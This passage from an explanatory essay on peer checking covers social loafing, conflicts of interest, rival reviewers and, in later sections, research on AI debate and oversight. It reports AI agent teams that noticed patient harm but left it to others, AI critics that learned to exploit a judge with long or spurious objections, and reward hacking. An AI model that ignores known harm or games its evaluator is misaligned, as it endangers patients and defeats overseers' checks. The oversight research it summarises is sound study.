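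When two people share a check, each may put in less effort and leave it to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. In experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and pairs did better than individuals.

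The person who asks for the check may also be less careful. In Westbrook's simulation, less experienced nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first and knew a second nurse would follow.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among AI agents. They had either one agent or a team write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

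In each team, a manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another, and every agent ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

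Peer review didn't reliably close the safety gap. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either. The most useful single change was making one coder the safety lead, with the power to alter any file, although this worked unevenly on two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

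To find out why, another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether anyone had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Some noticed the harm but treated dealing with it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The single agent's advantage over the team, averaged over the models, was 24 points, and 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. The safety document seems to work differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

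The evidence for this explanation was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. And because the goals conflicted, a low safety score may reflect a decision to save money as well as a failure to check.

The sepsis result is still relevant to the engineer's problem. If one person does the calculations for the floors and another does those for the façade, each may assume that the other has included the weight of the cladding, and a reviewer who sees only one part will find nothing wrong with it. She should make one colleague responsible for finding loads that nobody has counted, show him the whole building, and let him delay the steel order.

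### When to compare

Under a rule from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, two people each finish their own assessment before they compare conclusions (Patient Safety Solutions, *Double Check on Double Checks*, 2019). If they talk earlier, one of them can be persuaded to drop a correct doubt. In one simulated trial with pairs of nurses, the first nurse sometimes voiced a concern and the second falsely reassured her.

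Once both have finished, they should talk. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which exchanging arguments led people to give more weight to an adviser's opinion. The engineer and her colleague should also compare their loads line by line, which will reveal her missing cladding and his excess for the floor finish. They should do this even when the totals match, because different mistakes can produce the same total.

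Two people whose figures differ have to settle the difference by checking the drawings, because people who want to agree can adjust their figures until they match. Barchard and colleagues suggest that people who type data twice should focus on matching both versions to the original sheets rather than to each other, and that a new person might correct the mismatches.

Paperwork is a poor guide to whether any of this has happened. Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often count a check as done if it was recorded, regardless of how the nurses did it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine and the second check had become "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The right-hand column below lists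 signs that are easier to trust than a signature.

| What the agent does | Signs that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Chooses a peer who could find the error and is free to report it | The peer objects to juniors' work but never to the agent's |
| Writes down an answer, and a rule for combining estimates, before hearing the peer's | The agent's final answer is nearly always the first one |
| Gives the peer the question and the source material, and holds back the answer and the working | The peer asks what figure to expect, or works from the agent's list |
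| Makes one named person responsible for a specific kind of fault, with the power to get it fixed | The peer can't say what he checked, or someone noticed a problem and left it to others |
| Compares the working line by line after both have finished, and settles differences from the source | One of them changes a figure before anyone has looked at the source |

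## When the peer is biased

A colleague can recalculate an engineer's load figure from the drawings, alone and with plenty of time, and still tend to overestimate it. Perhaps he once saw a floor sag and has rounded everything up since. Or perhaps a steel supplier pays him commission, which gives him a conflict of interest, meaning that he benefits if the engineer believes a particular answer, whether or not it is true. Either way he is biased, because his errors are consistently in one direction. He may be sincere, and he isn't her rival, since he gains nothing from her failures as such.

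The word "bias" comes from the game of bowls. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it would curve, according to an excerpt from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this definition is too broad. In its example, a referee who misunderstands a rule and keeps penalising the wrong player, equally often on both teams, is incompetent but doesn't favour either team. The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a consistent error needs the same correction whether it comes from favouritism or a misread rule.

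### Known and unknown slants

Suppose a thermometer always reads 0.8 degrees high. A nurse who knows this learns as much from it as from a perfect one, because when it shows 38.8°C, she knows the patient's temperature is 38.0. But if she knows only that it reads between 0 and 2 degrees high, the patient could be anywhere from 36.8, which is normal, to 38.8, which is a fever. Taking the temperature again doesn't help. She can subtract 1 degree as a best guess, but she may still be wrong by up to a degree either way, so she should give the reading less weight.

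The error also has to stay the same after the nurse starts correcting for it. A thermometer doesn't read higher because she subtracts 0.8, but an adviser who expects people to mark down his figures can raise them.

### Paying advisers to exaggerate

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when an adviser has a reason to exaggerate and the listener knows it. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators for six rounds. In each round, advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed how much money it held. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth,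 less for a worse guess, and nothing if they missed by more than $5.

The researchers paid some advisers on the same scale as the estimators, so that both gained from an accurate guess, and told the estimators so. They paid the other advisers more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of the estimators who heard from these advisers were not told this. The others saw a note in large bold type, just below the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. All the advisers also recorded a private estimate and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

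The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the averages for each group.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (undisclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

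Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested estimates that were $3.32 higher than their private ones when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 higher when the estimator did.

The estimators then discounted the advice too little. Their average guess was $3.35 below the average suggestion without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure. They took off an extra $2.67, but the advisers had added an extra $4.00. Neither the extra discounting nor the resulting rise in the guesses was statistically significant, but the increase in the estimators' errors was. With disclosure, the estimators earned less ($1.25 a round, against $1.59) and the advisers earned more ($1.86, against $1.50), though both differences narrowly missed significance.

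People generally undervalued the jars, so the guesses made with disclosure averaged almost exactly the right amount, although individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict. By that standard, the average error was $3.41 when the adviser gained from accuracy, $4.52 when the adviser had an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 when the conflict was disclosed.

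Estimators who read the note learned the direction of the bias but not its size. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after considering a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down, while others read that it was random. Their answers followed the suggestions, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference.

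A listener may also worry about giving offence when the conversation is face to face. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe research in which people felt pressure to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because rejecting it would look like distrust. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. The engineer should probably not settle on a figure while her colleague is at her desk.

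Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. An adviser who expects people to discount his figure may raise it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. A 2011 follow-up found that advisers considered biased advice less wrong after a disclosure, which supports the second explanation, though both could easily operate together.

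### When disclosure helps

The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't turn down the payment that gave them a conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared advisers who couldn't avoid a conflict with advisers who could. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while listeners could see only nine of the dots. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

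In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the listener was accurate or $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option attracted 63 percent of advisers who could keep their choice secret and 33 percent of those who would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35 percent of listeners came within ten dots of the truth, up from 14 percent.

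Voluntary disclosure worked about as well in a third experiment, in which the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen to say nothing. Twenty-three percent of these advisers took on the conflict, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 39 percent when conflicts were kept secret. So disclosure helped mainly by discouraging advisers from taking on a conflict, and it did much less for listeners whose adviser took one on anyway.

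A reputation can also restrain an adviser, but disclosure may weaken its effect. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2020), listeners chose between two jars of coins based on an adviser's valuations. The adviser earned 75 cents from each listener who picked him and another 50 cents if that listener chose a particular jar. Listeners rated advisers with up to five stars, and later listeners could see the average. When the bonus wasn't disclosed, advisers showed no bias, valuing a jar about the same whether or not it carried the bonus. When it was disclosed, they valued the bonus jar 52 cents higher. The difference was small for jars worth about $18, and only marginally significant in the strictest analysis, but listeners didn't correct for it. Given the same pair of valuations, those who knew about the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the bonus jar than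 those who didn't.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Cain and Banker discuss experiments by Koch and Schmidt, in which listeners got feedback and advisers had reputations, and by Church and Kuang, in which listeners could punish bad advice. They reply that the advisers in these experiments knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In ordinary life, an adviser can nearly always claim to have made an honest mistake, and often the claim is true. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the argument rests on how the experiments were designed, which anyone can check. Deck and Tracy's result also fits the argument, since their advisers had reputations but could always claim to have misjudged a jar.

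A colleague who rounds up, or who earns commission on steel, can make the same claim. The engineer would therefore be taking a risk if she asked him about his interests and then relied on herself to discount what he tells her. She would do better to ask anyone with a stake in the answer to pass the job to someone else. If she can't avoid him, she should get a second opinion from someone with no stake. Deck and Tracy note that in the 2011 follow-up, listeners did discount a conflicted adviser's advice when they also heard from an unconflicted one.

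### Calling a critic biased

A listener can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound critic as biased. One cause is what psychologists call naive realism, the assumption that one's own view is what the facts show. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne explains that people who assume this expect any objective person to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they first wonder whether that person has missed some of the evidence. If not, they conclude that the person must be biased.

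In one study that Ballantyne cites, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than those who agreed did. Naive realism would predict this, but some students may also have distrusted the decision because they already thought the president was self-serving.

Kelly's definition suggests another reason why people so readily accuse others of bias. If bias is a systematic departure from the truth, then whom a person considers biased depends on what she believes the truth to be. Suppose the engineer has left the cladding out of her calculations for every beam in the building. A colleague's correct figures will consistently seem too high to her. She could carefully record every discrepancy as evidence of his bias, when all of them are due to her own mistake. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses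 his account to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one.

Ballantyne considers four ways of arguing that a critic is biased, any of which she might use to discount him. One is to reason that her figure is right, so his is wrong, and since he has the same drawings and skill and hasn't made a slip, he must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss any critic, including one who knows far more.

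She could argue instead that the evidence rules out his view. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of Earth from space, so something other than missing evidence must explain what they believe. This argument is fair when the evidence is that strong, but in most disputes people care about, the evidence is weaker.

She could also argue that one of the two must be biased and that she has looked for bias in herself and found none. The philosopher Richard Fumerton comes close to this when he writes that he has more self-knowledge than many academics he knows, and can therefore sometimes discount their disagreement. But because of the bias blind spot, a biased person who looks inward will usually find nothing either. Ballantyne compares her to a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can impair a person's reasoning while it still seems perfectly clear. If the pilot doubts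 her fuel calculation, she can't settle the matter by going over it again. She needs an oxygen detector, or something else that the altitude doesn't affect.

The most promising argument points to a specific cause of bias. Ballantyne takes an example from Christensen. You hear two students, Kirsten and Aksel, compete in a music contest. You think Kirsten played much better, but the man beside you thinks Aksel did. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because fathers tend to favour their children regardless of who played better.

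Even if you identify a cause of bias, you can still be wrong to dismiss a peer. Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, so you have to look for things that counteract a bias as well as things that cause one. People who assume they are objective rarely do this. The cause also mustn't apply equally to the person making the charge. Kirsten's mother can't dismiss Aksel's father on the ground that parents are partial, because she is a parent too.

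Ballantyne concludes that people can justify a charge of bias in easy cases like the father's, but much less often than they suppose in difficult ones. When they can't, they lose an excuse for ignoring the critic and should usually become less confident. Kelly is less pessimistic about people who really are unbiased. He holds that, other things being equal, they are in a stronger position to resist doubts than biased people are, so whether someone is in fact biased may matter. Matheson's *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024) criticises Kelly's treatment of bias and disagreement, and Kelly answers his critics in *Bias Defended* (2024).

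The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* supports the objection with the example of a man who has a perfect inner sense of direction but no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around, he points north ten times out of ten. He is reliable, but the reviewer thinks he is no more rational in trusting himself than someone who guesses. Whoever is right about rationality, Kelly's point gives the engineer little to act on, because she would feel unbiased whether or not she was. She needs some equivalent of the oxygen detector.

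### Checking a peer for bias

An agent can look for bias in the peer's record on other questions, provided that something other than the agent's opinion has settled them. The engineer can compare her colleague's past estimates with the weights that contractors measured on site. If four of them were 28, 30, 31 and 31 kilonewtons too high, she can treat a new estimate of 530 as roughly 500. If one was 20 too low and the others were 10, 50 and 80 too high, the average error is again 30, but subtracting it would still leave her far from sure of the load. She should check her own estimates in the same way. The past questions also need to resemble the present one, because a colleague on commission from a steel supplier may be scrupulous about concrete but biased about steel.

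It also helps to know whether the peer ever speaks against his interest. Suppose the colleague on commission objects that the load is too low in 90 percent of the cases where it is too low and in 60 percent of the cases where it is right. His objection is weak evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. His approval is fairly strong evidence that the figure is right, with a ratio of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If he objected to every figure, his objections would not be evidence of an error at all.

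Stock analysts in the 1990s came close to that. Many worked for banks that wanted business from the companies whose shares they rated. Cain cites research showing that their "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by its end. Suppose, generously, that half the shares were good and that analysts gave "sell" ratings only to bad ones. At 50 to 1, they would have recommended buying all the good shares and 96 percent of the bad ones. A "buy" would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.96, making it almost useless as a sign of a good share, while a "sell" would be conclusive evidence of a bad one. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy".

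A concession is weaker evidence if the peer loses little by making it. Cain mentions research in which managers who gave bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while. A colleague who admits that one bracket is stronger than necessary may then find it easier to persuade the engineer to use a heavier beam.

Finally, she can set aside his character and check his reasons against the drawings. This is the safest check of the three, but it doesn't protect her from a one-sided selection of true reasons. Ballantyne makes a similar point about a juror who knows that each lawyer has picked experts who suit that lawyer's side. The juror may discount an expert's opinion even without any sign that the expert is biased. Similarly, the colleague on commission might find every load the engineer has left out and never mention one she has counted twice. If she corrects only the errors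 he reports, her total may still be too high even though each correction is right. She should also ask someone to look for loads she should take out.

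## When the peer is competing with the agent

Suppose the engineer's firm has asked her and her colleague for rival schemes for the same building, and will build the cheaper one. She shows him her load figure anyway, because nobody else knows the site as well. A higher figure would call for a heavier beam and make her scheme more expensive, so he would like her figure to come out high. Or he may notice that she has left out the cladding and keep quiet until it is too late for her to fix it.

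A rival chooses what to tell the engineer based on how it is likely to affect her. The advisers in the coin experiment exaggerated more to listeners who knew about their pay, and a rival can adjust his figures in the same way. He can also exaggerate one day and understate the next, so his record may show no average error for her to subtract. He also gains when she does badly, which gives him a further motive to mislead her.

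### What a rival can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey when his interests differ from his listener's and he can say anything at no cost. Economists call this "cheap talk". The adviser knows the truth, $t$, and sends a message. The listener then makes a decision, $y$. In the standard case, which a 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through, $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two sides' losses are

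$$\text{listener: } (y-t)^2 \qquad \text{adviser: } (y-t-b)^2$$

The listener wants the decision to equal the truth. The adviser wants it to be higher by $b$, his bias, and the listener knows $b$.

The adviser can't credibly report the exact truth. If the listener believed his reports, he would report $t+b$ and get the decision he wanted. If she subtracted $b$ to correct for this, he would report $t+2b$, and so on.

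He can still credibly say something vaguer, such as whether the truth is below or above some cutoff $c$. If he says "below", her best decision is the middle of the lower range, $c/2$. If he says "above", it is the middle of the upper range, $(1+c)/2$. He will be honest on both sides of the cutoff only if he has no preference between those decisions when the truth is exactly $c$. He would then like a decision of $c+b$, so that value must lie halfway between them:

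$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the truth is 0.25, so the adviser wants a decision of 0.35. If he falsely says "above 0.3", the listener chooses 0.65, which is 0.30 higher than he wants. If he honestly says "below 0.3", the listener chooses 0.15, which is 0.20 lower than he wants. He is better off being honest because the upper range is so wide that exaggerating would overshoot his preferred decision by more than honesty falls short of it.

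Suppose the load on the engineer's beam is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 600 kilonewtons, and her rival would like her estimate to be 20 too high. Because 20 is a tenth of the range, he can credibly tell her only whether the load is below or above 460. If the true load is 500, he says "above", and she settles on 530, the middle of the upper range. If he says "510" instead, she should conclude only that the load is above 460.

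An adviser with a smaller bias can divide the range more finely. Each part has to be longer than the one below it by $4b$, so $k$ parts fit only if

$$b < \frac{1}{2k(k-1)}$$

An adviser can credibly distinguish three parts only if his bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so one with a bias of 0.1 can't manage more than two. With a bias of 0.05, he could credibly say "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" or "above 0.47". At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff for two parts reaches zero, and an adviser with that bias or more can convey nothing, however much he knows. For the engineer, this happens once her rival wants her figure to be 50 kilonewtons too high.

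The adviser loses by this too. With no information, the listener's average loss, measured as squared error, is 1/12, or 0.083. When the adviser's bias $b$ is 0.1 and there are two possible messages, her loss is 0.031. His average loss is always larger than hers by $b^2$, or 0.01, so it is 0.041. If he could prove the exact truth to her, her loss would be zero and his would be 0.01. An adviser with a bias this small would therefore gain by giving her something she can check.

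Real listeners may do worse than the one in the model, who draws the right conclusion from every message and so isn't misled on average. The estimators in the coin experiment knew which way their advisers leaned and still discounted their advice too little. The model also leaves out reputation and the risk of getting caught, which can make an adviser more honest. Its adviser shares some of the listener's aims, since both want a higher decision when the truth is higher. A rival who wanted only to make the engineer as wrong as possible could convey nothing by cheap talk, because any message that helped her would work against his aim.

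### Competitors who mark one another

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured how far people mark down their competitors. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1, based on one envelope picked at random from each person's box. One of the experimenters did the same as supervisor. Later a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the results, counted and assessed all the envelopes.

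Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and competed for a $25 prize, which went to the most productive person in the group. In one version of this contest, pay depended only on the supervisor's assessment, while in the other it also depended on the peers' assessments. The table gives the average number of envelopes per student.

| | Piece rate | $25 prize, peers' ratings don't affect pay | $25 prize, peers' ratings affect pay |
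|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.65 | 14.78 | 12.30 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.12 | 12.29 | 9.63 |
| Adjusted for quality by peers | 11.74 | 11.34 | 7.60 |

When ratings affected pay, students underrated their rivals, crediting them with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did, a shortfall of 21 percent. When ratings didn't affect pay, students still credited their rivals with almost one too few, though this gap falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that it was an emotional and perhaps unconscious reaction to competing. Under piece rates, students slightly overrated one another, but this could easily be chance.

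Students were less fair when rating the quality of a rival's work than when counting the envelopes. The researchers estimated that when ratings affected pay, a student who had completed as many envelopes as the rater lost about 0.19 on the quality scale and almost nothing on the count. Raters systematically undercounted only the rivals who had completed more than they had, reducing a lead of four envelopes to three. A few students lied outright, crediting a rival with no envelopes in nine of roughly 280 assessments.

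Students also worked less when their rivals' ratings counted. Only 60 percent expected the others to count their output correctly, compared with 88 percent across the experiment. Once the researchers controlled for that expectation, quality-adjusted output was no longer lower than under piece rates. But the students were asked what they had expected at the end of the session, so some of their answers may reflect how the session had gone.

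All these figures come from the 2007 working paper. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) reached the same main conclusions in the version they published in the *American Economic Review*.

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied work that is harder to score than envelopes. They built a small imitation of scientific publishing, in which 144 people drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. Each person also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the artist. In one condition, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the artists on display split the reward, so a reviewer could earn less if other people's pictures got in.

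*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, written by one of the researchers for The Conversation, reports that under competition some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures competing with their own, and reviewers agreed less with one another. Hiding the artists' names didn't prevent the deliberate marking down, because a reviewer only had to know that a picture was a competitor.

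The researchers also asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures, and collected 23,627 ratings. Competing reviewers rejected more pictures, but the ones they accepted were no better on average, because they also rejected more good ones. Balietti told Times Higher Education that this was most likely because reviewers had marked down their rivals. Reviewers who weren't competing accepted more poor pictures. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative.

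### What a rival is good for

Whether a rival's mistaken objection is worse than a friend's mistaken approval depends on the work. An engineer may prefer to have a rival check her calculations, because an objection to a sound one wastes only an afternoon, while a beam may fail if a friend approves a bad one.

A rival also has a reason to search hard. A friendly colleague can stop after ten minutes if nothing looks wrong, but a rival who wants her scheme to lose may keep reading the drawings until he notices the cladding. If he then points it out, his motive hardly matters, because she can check the drawings herself. But she has to make sure that he gains by speaking up. He can use the fault to win if the firm invites objections before it chooses a scheme, but he may prefer to wait if she asks him privately.

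*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A rival's bare verdict is cheap talk, while a reason the engineer can check against the drawings is verifiable. The rival can still leave things out, as the colleague on commission could.

Checks can also fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people checking an AI model's claims, bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If each rate is at most 5 percent, a false claim gets through at most about 10 percent of the time. The engineer should estimate these rates from difficult cases, because a rival can choose claims she is likely to check badly.

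Researchers who disagree sometimes put their rivalry to use through an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed. The two sides design a study together, often with a neutral third person helping to run it, and state beforehand what each would conclude from each possible result. Neither side can then easily dismiss a result it dislikes by attacking the design. Similarly, the engineer and her rival could agree, before looking at the architect's drawings, that the drawings will settle which beam carries the cladding. This works only if some outside test can answer the question and both people are willing to lose, and even then they may still disagree about what the result means.

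### Two AI models before a judge

AI researchers have tried to get the same benefit from models that argue against each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model judges between them, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. If one model presents a thousand-line calculation with one wrong line, its opponent can point to that line, and the judge can check it alone. In theory, this lets a weak judge verify a great deal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can certify the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a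 moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the paper argues that any account of supervision also has to address how models learn. The theory also assumes that the judge gets the final check right, and experiments suggest that many judges get it wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the people started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When people heard from a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy hardly changed (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after).

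Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the debates took people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. Pooling the answers of several people who had read the same debate, and giving more weight to those who were more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

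These results may be mixed partly because some judges don't check what the critic tells them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming or logic problems and defend its answer before a weaker judge, with or without a critic. In three of the five pairings of model and judge, the critic made the verdicts clearly more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

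In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to cite the critic's objections as evidence without checking them. Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit in any pairing. Five pairings is a small sample, and because the critic was free to agree with the answer, the results support independent criticism more than rivalry.

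In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), the critic competed with the solver whose answers it criticised. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge. The model often learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model both to solve hard maths problems and to argue that a given solution was wrong. If a share $r$ of the judge's votes went to the solution, the solver earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$, so one could gain only if the other lost.

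With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The gain in best accuracy is small, but without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak, and a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

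The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic less room to explain a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues, which they also discuss, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

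*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation did better than debate. The study used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. When cooperating, the models looked together for the "crux", the claim their disagreement depended on, and either could change its answer. The idea comes partly from Double Crux, a technique for resolving disputes between people.

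Small AI judges choosing between two answers were right 62.1 percent of the time after the joint search and 49.2 percent after a debate, which is about chance. When they read each model's arguments with no exchange between the models, they were right 57.0 percent of the time.

However, after the joint search the models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, which left the judge few disagreements to settle. One judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it almost never caught the mistake when they agreed on a wrong answer. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than the joint search, although a judge wouldn't normally know which model was better. With stronger judges, debate scored about 3 points higher. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest one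 would be a problem for either method. A joint search for the crux is therefore probably better suited to colleagues who disagree than to rivals.

### Taking away the advantage

To get a fair review of the engineer's scheme, the firm can ask someone who isn't competing with her. Telling her rival that his opinion won't affect the choice may not be enough, since the students in the envelope contest seem to have marked one another down a little even when their ratings changed nobody's pay. The firm could also ask the loser to check the winner's loads after it has chosen a scheme. He would have nothing left to win by then, but he might still resent losing.

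An organisation can also change the rewards so that one person's success doesn't take anything away from another. The article in The Conversation suggests longer-term funding for scientists, and journals that, like *PLoS ONE*, don't require a study to be important. Reviewers have less reason to keep a rival out of a journal that accepts all sound work. Such a journal may publish more weak papers, just as the exhibitions with fixed rewards let in more weak pictures.

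Rewarding reviewers for being helpful is riskier. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which members of six research laboratories solved problems and reviewed one another's solutions. Reviewing helped somewhat, since 78 percent of accepted solutions were correct, compared with 62 percent of all those submitted. Under open review, but not closed review, each solution a player accepted made others about 2 percent more likely to accept that player's next one. Open review therefore rewards people for taking part, but it also rewards them for accepting wrong solutions, and they could end up trading approvals.

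A neutral assessor avoids both problems if he knows the work. The letter carrier could tell whether an envelope would arrive, but he couldn't assess a beam, so the firm might need to pay an engineer from another office. If a full recalculation would cost too much, the engineer could rule only on the rival's objections. The experiments with AI judges suggest that he should check each objection against the drawings himself, and that one round of criticism may be enough.

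If the engineer must ask her rival, she should again ask which loads are missing, not what he thinks of the scheme. The students in the envelope contest were much fairer when they counted than when they rated quality. She can ask him to keep each objection to a few lines and name the drawing that supports it. If he writes only that the beam "looks light", she shouldn't order a heavier one until someone has found the missing load.

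## When the peer shares the agent's flaws

A colleague with no bias, commission or rival scheme can still approve the engineer's total of 460 kilonewtons if they both learned from a handbook that omits cladding from its list of loads. Even if he works from the drawings without seeing her sheet, they will get the same total, which will be too low.

He may be an excellent check on other errors, but he is most likely to stay silent about the ones she most needs someone else to find. He would probably have noticed if she had misread a dimension, but she might have caught that slip without him, unlike the missing cladding.

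### Where shared errors come from

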